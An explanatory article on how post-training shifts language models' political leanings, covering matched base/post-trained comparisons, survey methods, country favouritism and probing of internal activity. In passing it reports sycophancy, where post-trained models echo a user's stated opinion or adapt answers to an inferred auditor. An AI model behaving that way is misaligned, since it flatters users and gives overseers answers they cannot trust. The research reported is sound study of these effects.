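# How post-training changes the political and factual outputs of language models

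## Base models, post-training and how to compare them

A large language model is a neural network that produces text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Developers train a model in two phases. In pretraining, they run the network over an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and adjust its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) until it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) well. The result is a base model. Post-training is all the training after that, and it turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions, which is the kind of model almost everyone uses.

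Besides affecting helpfulness, post-training can change the political positions a model takes, how it expresses confidence and which facts it gets right. These changes may come from the example replies in the training data, the people or programs that graded the model's output, or the developer's written policy. Some changes remove a distortion left by pretraining, while others add a new one. To tell which is which, researchers first have to compare the post-trained model with its base model.

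### One prompt, two models

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) introduced InstructGPT, a post-trained version of its base model, GPT-3. In the published example, OpenAI asked both models to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 continued with more requests, to explain the theory of gravity, the theory of relativity, the big bang and evolution to a six-year-old. InstructGPT gave an explanation that began "People went to the moon".

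A base model is trained only to produce a likely continuation of a page. On a web page, a line like the prompt could easily appear in a list of similar exercises, so GPT-3's output is a reasonable continuation even though it fails as an answer.

### The stages of post-training

Post-training recipes differ between developers and have changed a good deal, as two well-documented examples from more than three years apart show. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, which released the data and intermediate models for every stage. The table covers Olmo 3 Think, the variant that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

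| Stage | Signal for InstructGPT | Signal for Olmo 3 Think |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Replies by human contractors, about 13,000 prompts | Replies by other models, about 2.3 million examples |
| Preference optimization | Contractors' rankings on about 33,000 prompts, which train a reward model | A strong model's reply set against a weak model's, 200,000 pairs |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | None | Automatic checkers, plus a model as judge for chat, about 105,000 prompts |

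Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. Given a prompt x and an example reply y, training raises π(y | x), the probability the model assigns to that reply, by minimizing −log π(y | x) over all the examples. This is still next-token prediction, but on narrower and more carefully chosen text. The model learns to imitate whatever the examples contain. For Olmo 3 Think, the replies to chat and safety prompts came from DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model. When cleaning the data, Ettinger and colleagues made a decision about political content by filtering out examples with an excess of "Chinese political values" in the reasoning.

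Preference optimization trains a model on comparisons between replies. In the version with a reward model, people rank several replies to the same prompt, and a second network learns to predict their rankings as a score r(x, y). The assistant is then trained to produce high-scoring replies. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual objective, which is to maximize r(x, y) minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have drifted from those of a fixed reference model. The penalty keeps the model from producing odd text that happens to score well. The result depends heavily on who the raters are. OpenAI hired 40 contractors using a screening test, and Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the procedure aligned GPT-3 to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly those contractors and the company's researchers, and not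 to human values at large.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the reward model. Given a chosen reply y⁺, a rejected reply y⁻ and the reference model π₀, it minimizes

−log σ( β [ log π(y⁺ | x)/π₀(y⁺ | x) − log π(y⁻ | x)/π₀(y⁻ | x) ] ),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In words, the chosen reply has to gain more probability, relative to the reference model, than the rejected one does. Nothing in the formula requires a human rater. For Olmo 3 Think, the chosen reply came from Qwen 3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen 3 0.6B, a model with about a fiftieth of the parameters, and nobody compared the two. Further fine-tuning on the chosen replies alone lowered a development model's average benchmark score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9, so the useful signal lay in the contrast. In principle any other trait that separates the large Qwen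 from the small one, political tone included, could come along with the skill.

The newest stage is reinforcement learning on checkable answers. In the method called GRPO, the model writes a group of replies to one question, a program scores each, and training makes the replies that score above the group's average more likely. In the Olmo 3 recipe, a mathematics answer scores 1 if it matches the reference and 0 otherwise, and code has to pass tests. No such program exists for a question about immigration, and for open-ended chat Ettinger and colleagues had another language model, Qwen 3 32B, grade each reply between 0 and 1. They drew part of the chat prompts from a collection of real conversations that includes political debates. People wrote many of the prompts in this recipe, but models and programs produced nearly all the replies and scores.

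Not every model goes through all of this. Tam (2026) points out in *The Neutral Mask* that Llama 3.1, which appears in many of the comparisons, had several rounds of supervised fine-tuning and DPO but no reinforcement learning. "Post-training" therefore refers to a different procedure in each model family.

### The system prompt

A deployed chatbot usually also has a system prompt, which is text that the developer places before the user's message, such as an instruction to stay neutral on contested issues. The prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so its effect ends when the developer deletes it. A habit learned in training remains in the weights, although a prompt may mask it.

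Prompting alone can make a base model behave much more like a post-trained one. OpenAI found that a suitable prefix put plain GPT-3 into an "instruction-following mode". Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT, which was post-trained, to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, but to GPT-3 with a prompt of worked examples only 71% of the time.

Political answers also change with the prompt. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, put US survey questions to 43 models, first with an instruction to answer as a voter and then with five other wordings. They measured agreement with Cohen's κ, on which 1 means identical answers and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Among the 33 models that usually took a stance, κ was about 0.7 for simple rewordings. An instruction to answer "as an LLM" changed the answers most, and several models then declined to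 take positions. Aldahoul and colleagues interpret the overall result as stability. That is reasonable for a model's general political direction, but with a κ of 0.7, a fair number of answers can still change while the weights stay the same.

A test run through a company's app measures the combined effect of the weights and the system prompt. A test on downloaded weights leaves out the company's system prompt, so its results may not match what users of the product see.

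### What a matched pair can show

The basic design is a matched pair, in which researchers give the same test to a base model and the post-trained model made from it. The two models share an architecture and a pretraining corpus, so a reliable difference between them must come from something that happened after pretraining. Good studies also control other variables. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026), for instance, holds the opening words, subject area and text length constant as well as the model family.

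Comparing a base model with its post-trained version does not show which part of post-training caused a difference. Bhatia and colleagues trained the same small Llama 3 base model on two public sets of example replies. On immigration questions, one set raised the share of neutral answers by 38 percentage points, while the other left neutrality almost unchanged and raised support for immigration by 15 points. Someone who compared the base model with only one of the trained models could attribute the shift to post-training, but could not know that a different set of examples would have produced a different shift.

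Comparing only the endpoints can also hide changes in between. On PopQA, a test of factual recall, Olmo 3 Think 32B scored 33.1 after supervised fine-tuning, 37.0 after DPO and 31.9 after reinforcement learning. The gain from DPO and the loss from reinforcement learning nearly cancelled out, leaving a net drop of 1.2 points.

Outputs alone also don't show whether post-training created a behaviour or strengthened an existing one. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) searched a matched pair of base and post-trained models for the components that carry a user's stated opinion into the model's answer. The base model already had these components, but in the post-trained model the ten strongest of one group had more than twice the effect (0.116, against 0.051 in the base model).

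For these reasons, some researchers supplement paired tests by examining models' internal activity, auditing training data, and doing controlled training runs that change one factor at a time. Others test reward models directly, or read what developers and governments say they want from a model.

### Threats to a fair comparison

The base and post-trained models in a pair do not handle test questions equally well. A base model may answer a multiple-choice question with another question or an essay, so researchers adapt the prompt, which can itself change the result. Bhatia and colleagues added the word "Response:" for base models only. In the sycophancy study, the sentence "I believe the answer is" was a subtler problem, because models learn in post-training that "I" is the user and "you" is the model. The researchers removed the pronouns, then reran the post-trained model with the same pronoun-free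 wording so that phrasing could not explain the difference. This precaution is worthwhile because the text around a question can matter a great deal. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), a preregistered comparison of seven pairs, it changed a post-trained model's labels as much as switching to a neighbouring model did.

Option order is a worse problem because it can produce a spurious finding. *JBBQ* (2024), a Japanese test of social bias with three options per question, spreads the correct answers evenly over the three positions. One base model picked the first option 73.4% of the time. Its post-trained version picked the first option 0.3% of the time and the third 78.8%. Comparing the two models with a fixed option order would have shown a huge change in "opinion", but much of it would have been a change in the position the model picked most often.

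The standard remedy is to ask each question with the answer options in every order and average the results. This works, but it makes a model that always takes the first option look perfectly balanced between support and opposition. Aldahoul and colleagues dropped one base model that behaved this way. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) put 25 US census questions to 43 models. With the option order randomized, base models' answers were split almost evenly, even on questions that most Americans answer the same way, such as whether they gave birth in the past year. On a political questionnaire, an even split scores as centrist. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) found that base models scored near the centre on orientation tests but leaned mildly left in free text, and he suggests that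 incoherent test answers may explain the gap.

Often the base model has not been released, so researchers cannot compare it with the post-trained version. Ettinger and colleagues note that this is the case for Qwen 3 32B. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Microsoft withheld the base version of Phi-4 over safety concerns. Matched-pair results come mostly from families with downloadable weights, such as Llama, Qwen and Olmo, and apply to the leading commercial chatbots only by analogy.

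### The base model as a starting point

A base model has no single political viewpoint for post-training to distort. Tam gave the base version of Llama 3.1 8B a set of unfinished sentences. It completed "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", and "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege". The post-trained version described the health proposal in neutral terms and offered a summary of arguments on abortion. The base model expressed whichever viewpoint the opening words suggested, so any average over its answers depends on the researcher's choice of prompts as well as on the training text.

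People also choose the text that base models are trained on. Olmo 3's developers filtered and reweighted web pages by quality, and in a late phase of base training they added instruction data and written-out reasoning, some of it generated by OpenAI's models. Because such a base model has already been trained on some assistant-style data, comparing it with its post-trained version may understate the effect of that data. Older base models are less affected by this problem. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) identifies OpenAI's davinci-002 as the last model in its comparison that was trained without synthetic text from earlier models.

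The best argument for using base models as the standard is that they resemble people more closely. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models predicted each of nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 participants in psychology experiments. Base models predicted responses better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. The average gap was small, 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models, but it grew from 0.02 in the Qwen 2 generation to 0.16 in Qwen 3.5.

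Human responses include human errors, however, and Binz and colleagues found some of the largest gaps on reasoning tasks, where they suspect that post-training replaces ordinary human biases with correct answers. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, which tests models on the distribution of traits in real populations, found the post-trained model equal to or better than its base overall in every family. The base model is thus a reasonable reference for simulating survey respondents or experimental subjects. Answers to factual questions have to be compared with the correct answer, and political lean with a named group of people, such as a party's voters or the general public.

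## Political questionnaires given to matched pairs

Thousands of people have already answered the questions in opinion surveys, so researchers can ask a matched pair of models the same questions and see which group of people each model's answers most resemble. Most of the questions are forced-choice, meaning they accept only fixed options such as support or oppose.

Early studies mostly tested post-trained models alone. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), Rozado gave eleven political orientation tests to 24 models, and most of the answers were left of centre, according to *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026). Potter and colleagues (2024) surveyed several post-trained models and had people debate with one. Trump supporters leaned more towards Biden after debating the model, according to Lerner and Yvon's *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some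 Political Parties* (2026).

The usual explanation for the lean was the pretraining text. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) traces this view partly to *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), which linked models' survey answers to the groups of people who are over-represented on the web. Testing that explanation requires the base models.

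### A scale built from American voters

Aldahoul and colleagues used the Cooperative Election Study (CES), which surveyed 60,000 Americans around the 2022 elections and another 60,000 in 2024. They took 46 questions from the 2022 edition on abortion, climate, guns, healthcare, immigration, policing, government spending and other matters. They prompted the model to pretend to be a US voter and answer with one word, "Support" or "Oppose". They then used principal component analysis, which finds the combination of questions on which respondents differ most, to turn each set of answers into one score. This score accounts for 32% of the variation in the answers and separates the parties well, with strong Democrats averaging about −3.1 and strong Republicans about +4.2.

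Aldahoul and colleagues tested three matched pairs: Falcon 3 from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, Llama 3.1 70B from Meta, and Qwen 2.5 7B from the Chinese company Alibaba. Each model answered every question ten times, five with "Support" listed first and five with "Oppose" first, and they took the most common answer as the model's response. They repeated the test with questions from the 2024 edition.

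| Pair | Shift towards Democrats, 2022 | Shift towards Democrats, 2024 | Conservative answers, base → post-trained (2022) | Variance of answers, base → post-trained (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 3 | 2.9 points | 2.4 points | 37% → 20% | 0.97 → 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.0 | 1.6 | 26% → 17% | 0.77 → 0.57 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.4 | 3.0 | 46% → 20% | 1.00 → 0.63 |

On the 2022 questions, the base versions of Falcon and Qwen scored within about a point of voters who identify with neither party. The base Llama scored −1.73, between weak and strong Democrats. After post-training, all three scored around −2.75, close to the average strong Democrat. Qwen shifted 3.4 points, nearly half the distance between the strongest supporters of the two parties. The three developers work in different countries, so a single company's policy can't explain why the models ended up so close together.

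In an exploratory analysis, Aldahoul and colleagues also report that post-training made the models' answers more ideologically consistent. They coded each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal answer as −1 and calculated the variance, which is 1 for an even mix and 0 if every answer is on the same side. The variance was 0.79 for the median voter and 0.61 for the average strong partisan. It ranged from 0.77 to 1.00 for base models and from 0.57 to 0.67 for post-trained models, about the same as for strong partisans.

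The drop in inconsistency, as measured by the variance, is the leftward shift expressed in other units. If a share p of the answers is conservative, the variance equals 4p(1 − p), so it has to fall whenever a share that is already below half gets smaller. For the base Llama, 4 × 0.26 × 0.74 gives 0.77, exactly the value in the table. A model that answered at random would score close to 1, as the base Qwen did.

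A model that scores near the average strong Democrat overall can still answer differently on particular issues. Aldahoul and colleagues also scored their post-trained models issue by issue, on a scale where 0 is the average strong Democrat and 1 is the average strong Republican. Llama 3.1 70B scored −0.21 on healthcare but 0.94 on immigration. Falcon 3 scored 1.23 on abortion, to the right of the average strong Republican. Across all models, the leftward tilt was strongest on healthcare, spending, climate and welfare. On guns, immigration and taxes, most models fell between the two parties.

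The base models' scores need more caution. Aldahoul and colleagues dropped the base model from a fourth pair, Mistral Nemo, because it always chose the first option. The other three usually gave the same answer in both orders of the options, with agreement above 0.85.

That check rules out a strong preference for the first position, but not a preference for the word "Support". A model that supported every proposal would pass the check, and would probably score near the centre because the survey mixes liberal proposals, such as a ban on assault rifles, with conservative ones, such as more spending on border security. The experiment therefore gives a much firmer estimate of the political positions of post-trained models than of those of the base models.

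### Reversed statements and the Political Compass Test

Asking a model about both a statement and its opposite shows whether it agrees with everything. *Only a Little to the Left* (Faulborn, Sen and colleagues, 2025) applies this check to 89 statements. Some come from the joint questionnaire of the European Values Study and the World Values Survey, two long-running academic surveys, and the rest come from the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz. GPT-4 wrote a paraphrase and a political opposite of each statement. Combining the original and these two versions with ten openings, one of them blank, gave 30 prompts per statement.

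Only one of the ten openings forced a choice, by asking for a rating from 1 to 5. With the others, the model answered in its own words and a trained classifier sorted the answers into agree, disagree, neutral and unrelated. Faulborn and colleagues discarded about a third of the data because the classifier's confidence was too low.

For the statements on each political side, they subtracted the share of answers that disagreed from the share that agreed. Calling the results B(left) and B(right), the overall score is

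(B(right) − B(left)) / 2,

which runs from −1 for a fully left-wing model to +1 for a fully right-wing one. A model that agrees with everything gets 1 on both sides and an overall score of 0.

Faulborn and colleagues tested base and post-trained versions of Falcon, Llama 2 and Mistral. In all three families, the base versions scored around zero and the post-trained versions scored further left. The CES experiment found a shift in the same direction, but Faulborn and colleagues used a different survey, older models and mostly free answers, so the shift is unlikely to come from one questionnaire's wording. Even the most left-leaning models were only about halfway to the extreme, and GPT-4 was near the centre.

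The base models' scores again changed with the wording of the prompt. The base Llama 2 7B scored moderately left when the prompt opened with "Give your opinion on the provided statement" and far right when it opened with "Please respond to the provided statement." Its post-trained version still leaned left with the second opening. An average of about zero can therefore result from large scores in opposite directions canceling out. Lerner and Yvon cite a 2026 study by Labat and colleagues that concluded that surveys can't assess the lean of base models at all, because their answers vary too much with the phrasing.

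Faulborn and colleagues included the academic surveys because they doubted the Political Compass Test, which many studies of language models rely on. The test places people on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. Its makers left little documentation of how they wrote the propositions or whom they tested them on. Some propositions are unrelated to politics, such as one on whether astrology explains things accurately, and others have wording that steers the answer.

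Whether GPT-3.5 gave a right-wing or left-wing answer on government assistance depended on the wording. It gave a right-wing answer on the Compass by agreeing that people who can work but refuse to "should not expect society's support". It gave a left-wing answer on the World Values Survey by agreeing that government should take more responsibility for ensuring that everyone is provided for.

Overall, GPT-3.5 looked more left-wing on the Compass than on the academic items. The two instruments ranked the study's eleven models similarly, with a Kendall's τ (1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones) of 0.71 on economic questions and 0.60 on cultural ones. The Compass can therefore give a rough ordering of models, but it is a poor measure of how far each one leans.

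*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) notes that the Compass also has an uneven mix of left-wing and right-wing propositions, but argues that this strengthens the evidence of a left lean on such tests, because models score strongly left in spite of it. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) likewise places most of its larger post-trained models in the libertarian-left quadrant. It treats this as a tendency among models that engage with the propositions reliably, not as proof that every model has a stable ideology.

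### Predicting a politician's next answer

In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025) put political questions to base versions of Llama 3.1 and OLMo. "Yes" and "no" were usually not among the ten most likely next tokens, so the researchers used in-context learning, in which the prompt contains worked examples and the model continues the pattern.

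Haller and colleagues took their examples from Smartvote, a Swiss website that compares voters' opinions with those of candidates. Each prompt listed one politician's yes-or-no answers to 60 questions, and the model had to predict the same politician's answer to one of seven statements about general values. They did this for 192 people who won seats in the Swiss parliament in 2023. They defined bias as the model's average probability of "yes" minus the share of politicians who said yes, so a positive number means the model overestimated agreement.

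| Topic of the statement | Llama 3.1 8B, base → post-trained | Llama 3.1 70B, base → post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| State security | +12.3 → +31.5 | +8.2 → 0.0 |
| Free market | +6.9 → −6.9 | +0.6 → +4.2 |
| Redistribution | +9.5 → +3.7 | +3.4 → +4.9 |
| Stay-at-home parenting | +17.7 → −28.9 | +21.0 → −26.5 |
| Digitalization | −26.8 → −73.1 | −23.5 → +0.9 |
| Crime | −3.6 → −26.4 | −2.9 → −18.8 |
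| Environment | +13.1 → +30.6 | +4.5 → +10.8 |
| Average size, ignoring sign | 12.8 → 28.7 | 9.2 → 9.4 |

The numbers are percentage points. Haller and colleagues describe the effect of post-training as moderate or small on most statements, and the 70B model's average hardly changed. But the 8B model's average more than doubled, and several scores changed sign.

Averages can hide large differences, as the parenting statement shows. About 30% of the politicians agreed that it is best for a child when one parent stays home full-time. Adding each model's bias score to that share gives the model's average probability of "yes", which was about 51% for the base 70B model and about 3% for the post-trained model. The post-trained model predicted "no" for nearly everyone, including the politicians who had said yes.

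When Haller and colleagues sorted the statements by political direction, the Llama and OLMo models showed no systematic lean. Only GPT-3.5 looked mainly liberal. These results don't necessarily contradict the CES results, because the tasks differ. Aldahoul and colleagues asked how a voter would answer without specifying the voter's politics, while the Swiss test indicated the politics through 60 examples. A model can give liberal answers by default and still predict a conservative politician's answers, and a perfect predictor would have zero bias whatever it answered when asked directly. Post-training also made Llama a better predictor, raising the 70B model's accuracy from 54.5% to 83.9%.

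Some bias scores have no political meaning. The base version of OLMo answered "no" to all 1,222 prompts, so it appeared to oppose both free markets and redistribution.

The worked examples teach a base model to answer yes or no, which makes the comparison possible, but they also influence the lean that the test is supposed to measure. When Haller and colleagues replaced the politicians' answers in the examples with random ones, the scores stayed roughly as stable across 50 paraphrases of each statement, but the bias often changed and sometimes reversed.

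### Taking sides between countries

A model can also favour one country over another. Bladon and Bent tested seven matched pairs of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on disputes such as one country shooting down another's military aircraft for entering its airspace. They used 28 pairs of countries, varied which country was the aggressor and averaged the results over both orders of the names.

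For each scenario, Bladon and Bent asked which country in the dispute acted more justifiably and, separately, which acted less justifiably. A model that really favours one country should name a different country in each answer. Only 31 of the 79 scenarios produced different answers in at least 70% of the combinations of model and language, and they based their main results on those 31.

They measured preferences in log-odds. The odds are the probability of one answer divided by the probability of the other. If a model gives China a probability of 0.75 and Japan 0.25, the odds are 3 to 1 in China's favour, and the log-odds is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. A log-odds of zero means the model favours neither country, and a negative value means it favours Japan. Each additional unit of log-odds multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7.

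With English prompts, the base version of Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15 for China, not reliably different from zero, and the post-trained version scored +2.91. These scores are natural log-odds, so China's odds rose from about 0.86 to 1 (46%) to about 18 to 1 (95%), roughly a 21-fold increase. Bladon and Bent describe the shift as 18-fold, but that figure compares the post-trained model with an even split, not with the base model.

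The other families changed less. All three Western models (Mistral, Llama 3 and Gemma) moved against China. Of the other three Chinese models, GLM and Baichuan moved towards China and Yi moved slightly away. The shift matched the developer's home region in six of the seven families. Seven tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly one time in eight, so the count alone is weak evidence. A test that also accounts for the size of the shifts gives p = 0.032. After post-training, only Qwen clearly favoured China. Baichuan ended at +0.17, GLM at −0.10 and Yi at −0.72.

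Post-training may have shifted the Western models simply by making them more decisive, which would multiply whatever log-odds the base models had. The Western base models already scored slightly below zero, so this alone would push them further against China. It can't turn Qwen's −0.15 into +2.91, so that shift needs another cause. China's rules on political content are one candidate, but the experiment didn't test any possible causes. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that they can't say which stage of post-training mattered, or whether the developer intended the result. Despite their paper's title, they didn't isolate the effect of human raters.

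Qwen's preference kept its direction under three other wordings of the question. An instruction to answer as neutrally as possible weakened the preference, from a score of 3.09 to 1.37, but didn't remove it. Among invented countries, Qwen rated the Chinese-sounding Zhaodong highest and the English-sounding Bretherland lowest.

When Bladon and Bent asked the post-trained models for one or two sentences of reasoning before the final choice, Qwen's preference for China became much weaker. Its log-odds fell to +0.84, and it chose China about as often as the other country. The odds of 18 to 1 therefore apply only when the model has to answer immediately, which is not how most people use a chatbot. GLM had almost no preference without reasoning, but with it, its log-odds went from −0.10 to −2.47, well against China.

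Mistral's scores in English deserve little weight. Its base version gave the two permitted answers a combined probability of 0.04%, so the log-odds describe a tiny part of its output.

### What forced choice can and cannot establish

Forced-choice questions can show that post-training changed which side a model picks when it has to pick one, but not how often it would pick a side if it had another option.

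Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, did allow a neutral answer, along with support, oppose and not sure. They collected 4,600 posts on X by politicians from 23 countries and asked models about each post in five ways, for example whether they agreed with it or supported it. Post-training raised the share of neutral answers in all three matched pairs: from 0% to 11.4% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 3.1% to 22.1% for Gemma 3 12B and from 5.1% to 16.2% for Qwen 2.5 14B.

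A survey that forces a model to answer "support" or "oppose" can't measure whether post-training made it less likely to take sides. If post-training had that effect and also made the model more left-wing when it does take sides, the survey would record only the shift to the left. Post-trained models also often present several viewpoints when they can write freely, which a one-word answer can't show.

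The neutral option affected consistency as well. Gemma's answers to the five versions of a question agreed 49.5% of the time after post-training, compared with 60.8% before. When Osman and colleagues left out neutral and unsure answers, the figures were 68.2% and 67.8%. Post-training made Gemma switch more often between neutrality and taking a side, but not between support and opposition.

The lean also depends on what the questions are about. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 75 Smartvote questions to 66 models and compared their answers with those of 184 members of the Swiss National Council. The models agreed most with members on the left and less with those further right. But when the models voted on actual Swiss referendums, they agreed most with two parties near the centre, Die Mitte and the FDP. Two models voted no on 83% to 94% of the referendums,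 whether the proposals were progressive or conservative.

Aldahoul and colleagues found a similar contrast in the United States. On 1,221 congressional votes, the models they tested spanned nearly the whole range between the two parties. The researchers suggest that political direction is usually obvious from a survey question but rarely from the text of a bill. A three-point shift on the CES is therefore good evidence about how a model answers opinion questions but weak evidence about how it would judge a particular bill.

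*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* found that answers also depend on who seems to be asking. They differed little whether the asker was an ordinary American, a student or a retiree, but shifted far more when the asker was a conservative. A political questionnaire may imply a certain kind of asker, such as a researcher. Because post-training can strengthen a model's tendency to follow the user's opinion, part of the leftward shift could come from the model adapting its answers to that implied asker. Testing this would require giving both versions of a model the same questions from a range of askers.

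The hardest thing to establish with forced choice is that a base model has no lean. Lerner and Yvon avoided questions altogether and measured perplexity, which is high when a model predicts a text badly. If P(t) is the probability that the model gives to a text t of L tokens, perplexity is

2^(−(1/L) log₂ P(t)).

They calculated perplexity for manifestos and parliamentary speeches from many parties, using five matched pairs from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. For manifestos in ten languages, they ranked five party families by how well each model predicted their text, from 0 (worst) to 4 (best), so equal treatment would give every party family an average of 2. In the base Llama 3.1 70B, social democrats averaged 3.3 and nationalists 0.4. In its post-trained version, they averaged 3.1 and 0.6. On speeches from the European Parliament, the parties' perplexities in base and post-trained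 models correlated at 0.99.

Base models thus already treat parties differently, and post-training barely changes this. This is consistent with the training text, in which *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) counted about three left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one.

However, perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, not whether it agrees with it. A model may predict a party's speeches badly because they use unusual words. The base Llama 70B also predicted conservative manifestos slightly better than those of socialist and other left parties, so the pattern isn't a simple left–right lean. Lerner and Yvon conclude that the unequal treatment comes from pretraining, while Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that post-training introduces or greatly amplifies the partisan lean. Both can be right, because pretraining largely determines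 how well a model reproduces each party's language, but post-training can still change how it answers direct questions.

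## Free-text answers and internal activity

Tam's *The Neutral Mask* compares one model, Llama 3.1 8B, before and after post-training. It examines both the model's free-text answers and the internal activity behind them.

### Partisan voices before, lists of arguments after

Tam gave both versions 84 unfinished sentences about contested policies, historical events, science and everyday matters, including the earlier examples on Medicare and abortion. The base model again followed the opening words. It completed "The Heritage Foundation promotes" with praise for free enterprise and limited government, as that conservative think tank might, and completed "The ACLU fights for" as the American Civil Liberties Union: "We work to ensure that people in prison are treated with dignity". The post-trained model described both organisations from the outside and listed their positions. The two versions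 gave similar advice on how to cook a steak.

Tam describes all 84 post-trained replies as neutral but reports no independent rating of them. At least one is open to dispute because it describes federal diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programs as "designed to promote diversity, equity, and inclusion". This accurately describes the programs' stated aims, but their opponents might not call it balanced.

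### Measuring partisanship inside the model

Each layer of a language model represents every token in a text as a list of numbers called a hidden state. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each hidden state contains 4,096 numbers. In the companion paper *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) ran 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress through the post-trained model and looked for information about each member's party in the hidden states.

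The tool for this was a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each number in a hidden state h by a weight and adds up the results:

s = h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + … + h₄₀₉₆w₄₀₉₆.

Training adjusts the weights until Republican tweets get high scores and Democratic tweets get low ones. The weights define a direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and s measures how far a hidden state lies along it. At layer 18, a randomly chosen Republican tweet scored higher than a randomly chosen Democratic one about 93.5% of the time. The hidden states therefore contain information about party, although a probe can't show whether the model uses that information when it writes.

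For *The Neutral Mask*, Tam calculated the same score for the 84 prompts in both versions of the model.

| Partisan score at layer 18 | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest to highest | −0.500 to 1.253 | −0.011 to 0.388 |
| Range | 1.753 | 0.399 |
| Mean | 0.101 | 0.169 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.070 |

The post-trained model's range of scores was less than a quarter of the base model's, but one outlier accounts for part of the difference. The Heritage Foundation sentence produced the base model's top score, almost five standard deviations above the mean. Without it, the base model's standard deviation would be about 0.20, still nearly three times that of the post-trained model.

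The political meaning of the scores is less clear. Democratic tweets averaged −0.086 and Republican tweets 0.080, so the post-trained model's mean of 0.169 would put it to the right of the average Republican tweet, but its replies didn't read that way. Tam also warns against treating the base model's scores as partisan, because the probe was trained on the post-trained model. The base model may represent party along a different direction, which only a probe trained on the base model's hidden states could find.

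The format of the prompts may also have narrowed the scores. Chat software normally adds markers that separate the user's message from the reply. Tam doesn't report whether the 84 prompts included these markers, but the replies suggest they did, because the post-trained model answered the unfinished sentences instead of continuing them. In the companion paper, the same model did continue such sentences, although Tam was also altering its internal activity.

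The prompt format matters because the companion paper used the hidden state of the last token. If *The Neutral Mask* did the same, every chat-formatted prompt would have ended with the same marker, while the base model's prompts ended with many different words. Hidden states taken at the same token would probably be more alike, regardless of what post-training had done to the model's politics. Giving both versions the sentences without the chat format would test this.

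### Breaking the score into features

A single score doesn't show which topics or styles contribute to it, so Tam trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates each hidden state as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. The dictionary had 32,768 entries, called features, and each hidden state could use at most 64. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as a topic or a tone.

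Tam labelled the most informative features by hand after reading the thirty tweets that activated each one most strongly. Five seemed to represent political content. For one of these, all thirty tweets were Republican attacks on the Biden administration, and for another, all thirty were Democratic advocacy for progressive legislation.

None of the five features was active in the post-trained model on any of the 84 prompts, but they were rarely active in the base model either, so the contrast is less impressive. Tam mentions the anti-Biden feature only for the Heritage Foundation prompt. A feature labeled "social justice" was active on six prompts, but three of those were about a healthy breakfast, retirement savings and buying a car, so the label is probably too narrow.

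The features help explain why neutral replies got slightly "Republican" scores. One feature, which responds to numbered lists, cited sources and formal language, accounted for 79% of the features' net contribution. Republicans wrote 18 of the 20 top tweets that Tam examined for this feature. The probe was built to detect party, but it had partly learned to detect a writing style that post-training encourages.

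But the features supply only a quarter of the mean score. About two thirds comes from a constant of 0.114 that the autoencoder adds to every prompt. Tam attributes this constant to the average position of congressional tweets. Unless the two calculations used different scales, that explanation doesn't fit the paper's other figures. The two groups of tweets average −0.086 and 0.080, so no mixture of them can average 0.114.

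### Disconnected or only less sensitive?

Steering tests whether a direction affects what the model writes. The researcher multiplies the direction by a strength α and adds it to the model's hidden state while the model generates text. Tam did this on 12 prompts, with five features and with the whole probe direction.

With the anti-Biden feature at strength 6, the base model completed "DEI programs in the federal government are" with "a joke", and with the progressive feature it wrote "not only a moral imperative, but also a strategic necessity". The post-trained model gave an institutional description both times. Tam concludes that partisan structure remains after post-training but no longer affects the text, and that other influences could undo the resulting neutrality.

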